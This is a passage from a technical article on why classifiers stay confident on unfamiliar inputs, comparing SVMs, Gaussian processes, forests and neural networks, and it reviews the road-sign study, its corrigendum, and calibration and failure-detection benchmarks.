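Here a is the largest total difference between the kernel weights of any two classes. For two classes, with ε = 0.05 and a = 100, the probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 beyond 3.7 length scales. If a is a million, the required distance rises only to 5.7 length scales. This result depends on the network having no constant term. With a different offset for each class, an RBF network would approach unequal probabilities far from the data, as an RBF SVM generally does.

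### Averaging with a Gaussian process

The limits above are for single fitted functions, whereas Sollich's probabilistic SVM averages over many. Google PAIR, a research team at Google, explains that averaging lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs because training only loosely constrains a model's behaviour away from the data, so different models can be confident there in different ways. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay argued for the same kind of average over a classifier's parameter settings and described its effect as a "moderation" of the best single classifier's outputs.

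A Gaussian process classifier averages over functions directly. As *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) describes, the classifier starts with a prior distribution over score functions and updates it with the training data. It then converts each possible score y into a probability with the logistic function σ(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y)) and predicts the average of these probabilities.

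In a Gaussian process, the scores at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. If we know the scores y at the training inputs X, the score at a new input x has, with a prior mean of zero, a normal distribution with

mean = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

variance = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

These are the standard formulas for conditioning a normal distribution, which the course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* take from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook. With an RBF kernel, K(x, X) vanishes far from the data, so the mean returns to 0 and the variance returns to its value before training. The average probability is then exactly 0.5, because positive and negative scores are equally likely.

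Suppose there is only one training point, its score is known to be 3, and the prior variance is 4. (In real classification we observe only labels, so this score would be uncertain too.) The last column approximates the average using a formula from MacKay, σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where m is the mean of the score and s² is its variance.

| Distance in length scales | Mean m | Variance s² | σ(m), no averaging | Averaged probability |
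|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.53 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 3.93 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Averaging lowers the probability most at a distance of about one length scale. The column without averaging also returns to 0.5, because the mean returns to 0, so the kernel and the zero prior mean are enough to produce this limit. With a prior mean above zero, the distant probability would settle above 0.5. The variance is still useful because it distinguishes two kinds of input that both have a mean near 0 and a probability near 0.5. It is near 4 for an input far from all the data and small for one between two well-known classes.

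### A linear model with uncertain weights

Averaging in a linear model lacks this benefit of the kernel, because the mean score grows with distance instead of returning to zero. For example, a model with two features and no offset might, after training, have weights with independent normal distributions, with means 2 and 0 and a variance of 0.25 each. The score at an input (x₁, x₂) then has mean m = 2x₁ and variance s² = 0.25(x₁² + x₂²).

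| Input | Mean m | Variance s² | Single model, σ(m) | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| (1, 10) | 2 | 25.25 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| (1, 100) | 2 | 2,500 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 2.25 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 25 | > 0.99999999 | 0.998 |

The inputs (1, 10) and (10, 0) are about equally far from the origin and their scores have almost the same variance, but the averaged model gives the first a probability of 0.65 and the second 0.998. Moving along the second feature lowers confidence because the data don't determine the sign of its weight, so half the plausible models raise the score and half lower it. The first weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is positive in nearly all plausible models. Moving far along the first feature therefore raises the score in nearly all of them, even where there are no data to support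 the prediction.

Along (t, 0), the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio approaches a constant and the averaged probability rises to 0.998. This is slightly too low because the formula is inaccurate for probabilities close to 1. The exact average approaches 0.99997, the share of weight settings with a positive first weight.

The same reasoning applies to an ensemble of ReLU networks, which are trained separately on the same task. Far along a ray, each network gives nearly all its probability to one class, so the ensemble's average probability for a class approaches the fraction of networks that predict it. If three of five networks predict "stop", confidence approaches 0.6, and if all five do, it approaches 1. Monte Carlo dropout instead averages one network's predictions over random removals of its units. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) cites earlier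 work which found that both methods can give arbitrarily low uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general bound for ReLU networks with two classes. They placed a normal distribution on the weights of the last layer alone, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and left the other layers fixed. As an input moves away along any ray, the limit of its averaged confidence, computed with the same approximation as in the tables, is at most

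σ(‖μ‖ / √(π λ/8))

λ, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. In the two-feature example, ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 0.25, so the bound is 0.998, exactly what the formula gives along (t, 0). They proved a similar bound for a normal distribution over all the weights.

A limit below 1 improves on the single network, but it can be too close to 1 to matter. If the weights in the example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the bound would be only about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. Engineers can lower confidence far from the training data by assuming a larger prior variance for the weights, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that this also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs.

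Kristiadi and colleagues found both effects in experiments with the Laplace approximation, which centres the normal distribution on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the training objective. They tested networks on images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. On four two-class image tasks, the ordinary network's mean confidence on this noise was between 98.8% and 100%, and applying the approximation to the last layer reduced it to between 50.6% and 67.5%. But mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% for handwritten digits. The scaled noise was also a favourable test, because they had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on unscaled noise images.

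In tests with ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000 as input, the last-layer method cut mean confidence to 17.4% for a network trained on small photographs, not far from the ideal of 10%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, mean confidence stayed at 99.9%. An approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, lowered the digit network's mean confidence to 55.6%. The theorem doesn't cover ten classes, and even with two, a limit of 99.9% would be consistent with it.

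The bound stays above one half because the variance grows only with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The process has a mean of zero and almost no variance near the training data, so engineers can add it to a trained network without changing the network's mean scores. Far from the data, the standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and all classes end up with equal probability.

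The return to equal probabilities can be slow. If we add a variance of 0.01t³ to the two-feature example, the averaged probability along (t, 0) is 0.995 at t = 10, 0.95 at t = 100, 0.73 at t = 1,000 and 0.58 at t = 10,000. A larger constant would speed this up but also add more uncertainty near the data.

### From the limits to real inputs

Most of these results describe inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data, but real images can't because each pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their ReLU theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They also tested images of random noise, multiplying them by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on house numbers and two sets of photographs. When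 they forced the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, each of the four networks still assigned confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them. Networks can therefore assign high confidence to meaningless inputs within the range of valid images, though these inputs aren't typical of what a camera produces.

Normalisation also limits distance. Engineers often rescale each input's feature vector to length 1, which for a linear SVM keeps f(x) between b − ‖w‖ and b + ‖w‖. The score is then bounded, but the Platt probability can still be high. With ‖w‖ = 3 and b = 0, it can reach 0.998.

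Many modern networks use a similar step called layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data, for any training set. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

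Ziomek and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared loss, with the expectation taken over random starting weights. The guarantee depends on the training process, because they also show that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce unbounded outputs. Even where the guarantee holds, confidence can still be high. If a network's output serves as the log-odds between two classes, an upper limit of 10 permits a probability of 0.99995.

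There is also evidence that confidence often falls on unfamiliar images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that network predictions tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. They observed this on eight data sets, with changes such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs.

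Kang and colleagues traced this to the network's later layers, whose weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. The features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie outside them, so these features shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. When the researchers set the features near the end of a network to zero, the remaining output closely matched each class's share of the training data.

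This is consistent with the ReLU theorem, which concerns one input multiplied by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image showed rather than its overall brightness, and their own theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. The behaviour they found resembles that of an RBF SVM, whose score approaches b far from the training data. It has the same weakness, because a network trained on 90% stop signs would approach a confidence of about 0.9 in "stop". Their results describe averages over data sets, so a network can still be confidently wrong on individual inputs. They found exceptions, including inputs crafted to fool the network, and say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

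Even a method that behaves perfectly in the limit far from the training data gives no protection against an unfamiliar object that lies close to that data. A classifier measures distance using its features, and features chosen or learned to tell stop signs from lorry signs may barely reflect what makes a yield sign different. In the Gaussian process example, a yield sign half a length scale from the training point has an averaged probability of 0.91 of being a stop sign.

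In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues tested Gaussian processes built on features learned by neural networks. The one trained on ten classes of small photographs had a mean confidence of 56.5% on the extreme noise, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary network. On images from LSUN, a collection of scenes outside its ten classes, its mean confidence was 77.9%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 74.5%.

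## Controlled experiments with classes missing from training

A real unfamiliar object may lie quite close to the training data, so the results for distant inputs don't show how confident a classifier will be about it. Researchers can measure this by leaving a class out of training and then testing on it. Grimmett and colleagues did this with road signs in the study that the stop-sign example comes from. They published a conference version in 2013, and a journal version with more classifiers and data appeared in print in June 2016. A later corrigendum changed one of the main conclusions.

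### Two trained signs and five new ones

The images came from a public collection of German road signs. Grimmett and colleagues turned each image into numbers by recording how well it matched each of 200 small image patches. They trained seven classifiers on 200 images of stop signs and 200 of "lorries prohibited" signs. All seven classified 400 other images of the same two signs without error, giving an F1 score of 1.000. F1 combines precision (the share of images labelled "stop" that are stop signs) with recall (the share of stop signs that the classifier labels "stop").

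The new signs were roadworks ahead, keep left, right ahead, yield and a speed limit of 70 km/h. For each sign, the researchers repeated training and testing 40 times, with new patches and a new sample of images each time.

Of the seven classifiers, the linear SVM, the RBF SVM and LogitBoost each learn a single function. LogitBoost trains 500 small models in sequence, each focused on the errors of the earlier ones, then adds up their outputs and converts the total to a probability with a fixed S-curve. The other four classifiers average over many functions. Two are Gaussian process classifiers, one with a linear kernel and one with an RBF kernel. The third, the informative vector machine (IVM), is a Gaussian process classifier that needs less computation because it keeps only the most informative 40% of the training examples. The fourth is a random forest of 500 decision trees, each trained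 on a random part of the data, and its probability for a class is the share of trees that predict it.

Grimmett and colleagues measured uncertainty by normalised entropy. With c classes it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 gives an entropy of 0.08, 0.9 gives 0.47, 0.8 gives 0.72 and 0.5 gives 1.

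The table shows each classifier's lowest and highest mean entropy among the five new signs. The last column converts each value into the confidence of a single prediction with that entropy.

| Classifier | Lowest mean entropy | Highest mean entropy | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.999 to 0.993 |
| Linear SVM | 0.177 | 0.705 | 0.97 to 0.81 |
| RBF SVM | 0.407 | 0.641 | 0.92 to 0.84 |
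| Random forest | 0.394 | 0.904 | 0.92 to 0.68 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.569 | 0.925 | 0.87 to 0.66 |
| RBF Gaussian process | 0.546 | 0.934 | 0.87 to 0.65 |
| IVM | 0.539 | 0.931 | 0.88 to 0.65 |

LogitBoost classified signs from classes missing from its training data with near certainty, even though it combines 500 models. It adds the models' outputs, so when they agree, the total moves further from zero. A forest averages its trees' outputs, so its confidence cannot exceed that of its most confident tree.

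The fairest comparison is between an SVM and a Gaussian process classifier with the same type of kernel. The Gaussian process had higher mean entropy than the SVM on all five signs with either kernel. The gap averaged 0.26 with the linear kernel and 0.21 with the RBF kernel, and ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across individual signs.

These averages also show that the Gaussian process classifiers did not solve the problem. Under Chow's rule with a rejection loss of 0.2, a two-class classifier rejects an input when its entropy is above 0.72. Both SVMs had a mean entropy below this threshold on all five signs. The three Gaussian process classifiers had means above it on three signs and below it on the other two, so a reject option based on their confidence would probably have accepted many images of those two signs.

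Grimmett and colleagues found that the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign. They attributed this to its similarity to the "lorries prohibited" sign, which is also round with a red rim. A new class need not lie far from the training data, and the researchers say they can only hope that a kernel that separates the two training classes also separates them from everything else.

### How solid the entropy gap is

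The published table gives a "standard error" for each mean, some as large as 0.239. This label must be wrong, because entropy lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across runs can't be much above 0.5, and the standard error of a mean over 40 runs can't be much above 0.08. The figures are most likely standard deviations between runs. If so, the true standard errors are at most about 0.04, and even the smallest gap between an SVM and its matching Gaussian process is more than three standard errors.

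However, the runs overlap heavily, because each used 400 of the collection's 420 images of the lorry sign for training and testing. The forty runs therefore provide much evidence about the effect of choosing different patches, but little about how the results would change with a different pair of training signs. The researchers picked the two signs arbitrarily. They report that other pairs gave similarly accurate classifiers, but accuracy doesn't measure confidence on new signs.

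The experiment also doesn't isolate averaging as the cause, because an SVM and a Gaussian process classifier choose the kernel's length scale differently, and only the SVM needs Platt scaling. The software seems to matter too. The IVM only approximates the full Gaussian process, yet it did better in many of the tests, and Grimmett and colleagues suspect that its software library optimised the settings better. A cleaner test would compare a single Gaussian process classifier's averaged probability with the probability computed from its mean score alone.

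### Nearly constant scores from the RBF SVM

The RBF SVM's entropy varied little between images of the same new sign. Its standard deviation within a sign was between 0.03 and 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 for the linear SVM.

The pattern is clearer in the conference version, *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), by Grimmett, Paul and colleagues. It left out the forest and the IVM and tested five classifiers over ten runs, training them on 400 images of each sign instead of 200. The RBF SVM's mean entropy was between 0.255 and 0.335 on all five new signs, which corresponds to a confidence between 0.94 and 0.96. On two of the signs, the standard deviation between images was below 0.02. The linear SVM's mean entropy ranged from 0.043 to 0.642 on the same signs.

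This would happen if most new signs were so far from the support vectors that the decision value was reduced to the offset b. Grimmett and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that probabilities change only gradually far from the decision boundary, so they fall in a narrow range for inputs there. The cause could instead be that the images of a new sign resemble each other, but then the linear SVM's scores should have been nearly constant too.

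Even if the scores did collapse to b, this case differs from the earlier extreme of a very short length scale. With equal numbers of both training signs, that extreme would give b = 0 and, if the Platt curve is symmetrical, a confidence of 0.5.

The conference version also gives evidence against averaging as a general remedy. The linear Gaussian process, which averages over functions, was more confident than the RBF SVM, which uses a single function, on three of the five new signs. On one, its mean entropy was only 0.155, equivalent to a confidence of 0.98. Averaging over linear functions has little effect when nearly all of them agree, as in the earlier two-feature example. When the kernels matched, the Gaussian process always had higher entropy than the SVM, but on one sign the RBF versions were nearly equal, at 0.259 and 0.255.

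The Gaussian process classifiers were less confident in the journal version, where they had half as much training data. Grimmett and colleagues also noticed that the IVM became more confident in both its right and its wrong answers as they let it keep a larger share of the training examples. More training data from familiar classes may therefore also raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs, although the two versions differ in other ways and neither included a direct test of this.

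### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

To test whether high confidence leads to worse decisions, Grimmett and colleagues trained the seven classifiers to tell one kind of object from background, using three public data sets recorded on roads.

| Object | Training images (object / background) | Test images (object / background) | F1, SVMs | F1, Gaussian processes and IVM | F1, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
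| Traffic lights | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 | 0.938 to 0.956 | 0.941 to 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Pedestrians | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 0.903 to 0.912 | 0.911 to 0.914 | 0.744 |
| Cars | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 | 0.757 to 0.790 | 0.758 to 0.790 | 0.682 |

These tests don't leave a whole class out of training, as happened earlier with the yield sign. The "background" class is meant to cover everything that isn't the object, but 500 background images can't include everything a street contains, so some test images will still be unlike anything in training. The researchers kept the training sets small so that rare but serious mistakes would happen often enough to count.

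They first considered a system that accepts only predictions below some entropy limit and defers the rest, for example to a human. The SVMs and LogitBoost were more confident than the Gaussian process classifiers, both when they were right and when they were wrong. With a low entropy limit, the system would therefore accept more of an SVM's errors. With a Gaussian process, it would accept fewer errors but also fewer correct answers, so it would defer more often.

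In the stop-or-go experiment, a car must stop if there is an object in its path and should otherwise drive on. Stopping for nothing costs 1, and driving on when something is there costs R. If the classifier gives the object a probability p, driving on has an expected cost of pR and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car therefore drives on only when

p < 1 / (1 + R)

The limit is 0.5 when R = 1, 0.25 when R = 3 and 0.001 when R = 999. Grimmett and colleagues raised R from 1 to 10 million and added up the penalties for all decisions at each value. At the highest values of R, missing one pedestrian is penalized far more than stopping for every background image in the test set.

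The journal paper opens with its most striking result, a count of "catastrophic decisions". The linear SVM made 44, the RBF SVM 17 and LogitBoost 10. The random forest and all three Gaussian process classifiers made none. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

### The corrigendum

Part of this difference came from a fault in the SVMs' calibration. The bounds that Grimmett and colleagues had set for an optimisation prevented the SVMs from returning any probability between roughly 0.000001 and 0.0025. Some outputs that belonged in this range came out below it, so the classifier appeared far more certain that the road was clear than it should have.

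Suppose an SVM should have given a parked car a probability of 0.001. With R = 10,000, the limit for driving on is about 0.0001, so the vehicle would stop. If the fault moves the probability below 0.000001, the vehicle drives on and incurs a penalty of 10,000. From about R = 400 to R = 1,000,000, the limit stays inside the gap where no SVM output lies, so the SVM makes the same decisions even though the penalty for a miss becomes 2,500 times as large. The original graphs showed this as flat stretches in the SVMs' number of correct decisions.

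Grimmett and colleagues removed the fault and repeated the stop-or-go tests with more runs. Both SVMs improved, the RBF version more than the linear one. On traffic lights, the linear SVM still had higher costs than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic than before. On cars, the linear SVM was as bad as in the original paper, and the linear Gaussian process also made catastrophic decisions in the additional runs.

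That last result shows how fragile the original zeros were. If a classifier makes no catastrophic misses on 1,000 traffic lights, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a cost of a million per miss, that would average 3,000 per traffic light. At the most extreme cost ratios, a test of this size can't distinguish a safe classifier from a dangerous one, and one or two chance misses can reverse the ranking.

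The corrigendum also compares the real classifiers with two simulated ones, both of which are wrong 25% of the time. The "uniform" classifier is equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, while the "optimal" one makes mistakes only when it is uncertain. The optimal classifier's total cost was lower than or equal to the uniform one's at every R, so confining errors to low-confidence predictions can still reduce total cost a great deal. Most of the real classifiers fell between the two. Only the random forest avoided all high-cost errors on all three data sets, and it did so by being uncertain about everything.

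In their revised conclusion, Grimmett and colleagues say the Gaussian process classifiers are slightly better than the SVMs at estimating their own uncertainty, because the SVMs are overconfident. They no longer claim a consistent difference in high-confidence decisions. They also note that they did not control for the calibration method or the kernel, either of which could have affected the results.

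The fault hardly affects the entropy results for the new signs. It can lower the entropy of a prediction by at most 0.025, because a probability of 0.0025 has an entropy of 0.025 and one close to zero has an entropy close to zero. The smallest entropy gap between an SVM and its matching Gaussian process was 0.09. The evidence that SVMs were more confident about unseen signs therefore still holds, but most of the original evidence that this led to worse driving decisions does not.

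### Why entropy and cost can disagree

Mean entropy depends on all of a classifier's predictions, but at a high R the total cost depends on the few obstacles to which it gives a tiny probability. An invented example compares two detectors on the ten obstacles on which they do worst. Detector A gives nine of them a probability of 0.3 and the tenth 0.00000001, while detector B gives all ten 0.01. Mean entropy on these obstacles is 0.79 for A and only 0.08 for B, so A seems much better at indicating uncertainty.

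| Cost of a miss, R | Drive on if p is below | Cost of A's misses | Cost of B's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Whether detector A's higher average entropy is an advantage depends on R. At R = 10, detector A stops for nine of the ten obstacles and detector B stops for none. At R = 1,000,000, detector A still hits one, while detector B stops for all of them.

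Grimmett and colleagues also used a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. They drew a window around a probability of 0.5, widened it step by step and recorded the share of a classifier's errors that fell inside. If a classifier is uncertain when it makes most of its errors, a narrow window captures most of them. The forest and the Gaussian process classifiers did better on this measure than the SVMs and LogitBoost on all three data sets, and this was still true in the corrigendum. Averaging moved the typical error towards 0.5 but didn't reliably remove the rare errors made with near certainty, which dominate the loss at high R.

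### The cost of a forest that is always unsure

The random forest had the best curve on the window measure and made no catastrophic decisions, but it would be poorly suited to driving. Its probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, even for images it classified correctly, so if R is large, the car stops for almost everything, including empty road.

The forest was also less accurate on the two harder tasks. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it found 60% of the 8,000 pedestrians and 55% of the cars, compared with 87% and 75% for the RBF SVM. Setting a high penalty for missing a pedestrian turns most of the forest's misses into stops, but also makes the car stop for background images with similar probabilities.

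A forest of 500 trees can return only multiples of 0.002, because its probability is a share of votes. It cannot return a value between 0 and 0.002, a gap almost as wide as the one in the faulty SVMs. From R = 500 upwards, the car therefore drives on only if no tree votes for an obstacle. The gap did no visible harm here because the trees were rarely unanimous, but a forest whose trees were unanimous more often could give a real obstacle a probability of exactly zero, and then no value of R would make the car stop.

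Engineers can partly correct the forest's low confidence if it ranks its predictions well. They can lower the threshold for accepting an answer or use Platt scaling to move its probabilities away from 0.5. But the rising curve that Platt scaling fits to familiar images would also raise the forest's confidence about a new sign, such as a yield sign. High entropy on new signs is useful only to the extent that entropy on familiar signs is lower. The forest met this condition in the road-sign test, where it was confident about the two signs it had trained on. In the harder detection tests, it was uncertain about both right and wrong answers.

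### Comparisons in other tasks

Other work on Gaussian process classifiers reports similar results, but much of it comes from the same group of researchers. *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier* (Berczi, Posner and Barfoot, 2015), which Posner wrote after co-writing the road-sign study, describes a robot that learns to judge which ground it can cross. An operator drives the robot for a short time while it collects examples of passable and impassable terrain, and it then classifies new terrain by itself. The researchers chose a Gaussian process for its uncertainty estimates, and they report that their method beat existing ones on real data in both accuracy and estimating uncertainty. The method also used a more detailed description of the terrain, so its lead doesn't measure the benefit of the classifier alone.

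Paul, Triebel and colleagues (2012) came closer to the missing-class design in *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates*, where they trained a Gaussian process classifier on fewer classes than the test data contained. They found that its uncertainty gave some indication that classes were missing, and proposed using it to choose which observation a human should label next.

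Active learning uses a classifier's uncertainty to choose which examples to label. If the uncertainty is informative, the chosen examples will improve the classifier quickly. Kapoor, Grauman and colleagues (2010) built such a system for recognising objects in images. As Grimmett and colleagues describe it, the system requests the correct label when the Gaussian process's score has a large variance, then learns from the answer. An SVM with Platt scaling has no such variance, so it can only select images near its decision boundary and would never select a yield sign with a confidence of 0.97.

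Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues compared the two approaches in a driving task and reported that an IVM's queries were more informative than an SVM's and that the IVM learned faster. This supports using Gaussian process uncertainty to collect training data, where an occasional confident mistake does little harm. Such mistakes matter much more when a car must decide whether to stop, and on that task the repaired experiment showed no consistent advantage.

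## Benchmark experiments on neural networks under changed data

Classifiers other than SVMs can also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. LogitBoost was the most confident classifier in the road-sign experiment, and the ReLU theorem predicts high confidence for neural networks far from their training data. Results are more mixed in benchmarks that test networks on many thousands of images closer to the training data.

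### Experiments from 2015 to 2019

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that are meaningless to people but that a network classifies with high confidence. They started with random images, altered them, kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in some class, and repeated this for many generations. With a network trained on handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, on images that looked like television static. With a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, changing individual pixels worked much less well, but a search over regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%.

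They then tried the "none of the above" remedy by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retraining the network and running the search again. Median confidence in the new fooling images fell to 12% for the photograph network but stayed at 99.99% for the digit network. Because these images come from a deliberate search, they show that such inputs exist, but not that a camera would often produce one.

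In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) instead tested networks on images similar to their training data. They found that a small network of 1990s design was close to calibrated, while newer and deeper ones were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. The training loss partly explains this overconfidence. Unlike the hinge loss, the logarithmic loss that most networks use keeps falling as scores grow. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

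Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which cut the ECE of that network to 1.3% with the constant T fitted on held-out images. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the offset B. It has the same limitation as Platt scaling, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training data.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested whether classifiers stay well calibrated when the data change. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising clicks, then made the test data progressively less like the training data, for example by adding blur, noise or fog to images at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unchanged images but lost much of its advantage under shift, and the method with the best calibration on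 unchanged data was often not the best on changed data. Ensembles degraded least on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

A higher temperature T would correct the network's overconfidence on foggy images, but engineers would need labelled foggy images to choose its value, and the same T would make the network underconfident on clear images.

### Calibration and ranking in newer networks

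Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent image classifiers were often both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors, and that their calibration worsened less under shift. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were among the best. The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured was therefore a property of the networks and training methods of 2017, and larger networks don't have to be overconfident.

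A reject option depends on ranking correct predictions above wrong ones by confidence, and better calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this ranking for five ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

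| Test images | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.827 | 0.837 | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| ObjectNet | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.810 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.684 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.624 | 0.554 |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places. On both, the ranking got only moderately worse. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. But ImageNet-A is a worst case, because its creators selected photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. The five networks are standard choices rather than the latest ones, and the newest design dates from 2022.

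Shin and Kim are concerned with errors that a system accepts because its confidence is high, but they measure how well confidence ranks predictions and don't report how many errors exceed a given confidence. A poor AUROC doesn't imply confident errors. If every prediction on ImageNet-A had a confidence near 0.3, the AUROC could be 0.55, and a threshold of 0.8 would still reject them all.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

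Every image in these tests belongs to a class the networks were trained on. A drawing of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but the network can still label it "dog" and may well do so. By contrast, a classifier trained on stop signs and lorry signs cannot label a yield sign correctly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a different task from detecting wrong predictions.

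A hypothetical system receives 1,200 images and can pass 200 of them to a human. The classifier gets 100 of the 1,000 ordinary photographs wrong. The other 200 images are either drawings of known classes, of which it gets 60 wrong, or objects of unknown classes, all of which it gets wrong. A perfect novelty detector rejects exactly these 200 images. A confidence threshold rejects a mixture of these and ordinary photographs, and the last column gives plausible but invented results for it.

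| The other 200 images | Errors before rejection | Errors left by novelty detector | Errors left by confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of known classes | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Objects of unknown classes | 300 | 100 | 120 |

On drawings, the novelty detector rejects 200 answers, of which 140 are correct. It does better than the threshold on unknown objects, where every answer it rejects is an error.

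Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers had studied these tasks separately, with different measures, although users want both for the same purpose, to avoid accepting wrong answers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, they compared methods on one scale, using familiar images, corrupted images, new subclasses and entirely new classes. No method consistently beat the network's plain softmax confidence across this range. The methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs helped only for a narrow set of shifts.

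Three years later, this baseline still did well in Shin and Kim's comparison with 18 other existing methods. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the smallest area possible for a classifier with the same number of errors, so a perfect ranking scores zero. On average over 77 tests with changed images, none of the 18 methods beat softmax confidence on ViT-B/16. On ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, only one did, and it combines softmax confidence with a second signal.

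Some methods built to detect unfamiliar inputs did very badly at this task. Deep kNN, which uses the distance to nearby training images in the network's feature space, had an AUROC of 0.49 on ViT-B/16. The Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how the features vary together, scored 0.42, so it ranked errors slightly worse than chance. On ConvNeXt-B it scored 0.81, below softmax confidence at 0.85. An engineer who picked a rejector for its record on unfamiliar inputs could therefore accept more errors on known classes.

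Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later questioned the scale itself in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They argued that averaging selective risk over all coverage levels gives too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence, and proposed instead averaging the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. The invented classifier in the opening section accepted 600 of 1,000 inputs and got 90 of them wrong, so this share is 9%, whereas its selective risk is 15%. The change altered the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets, but it doesn't overturn the case for the baseline. Shin and Kim also report the new measure, and on the same three networks softmax confidence again lost to at most one of the 18 methods.

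### Adding a second signal to confidence

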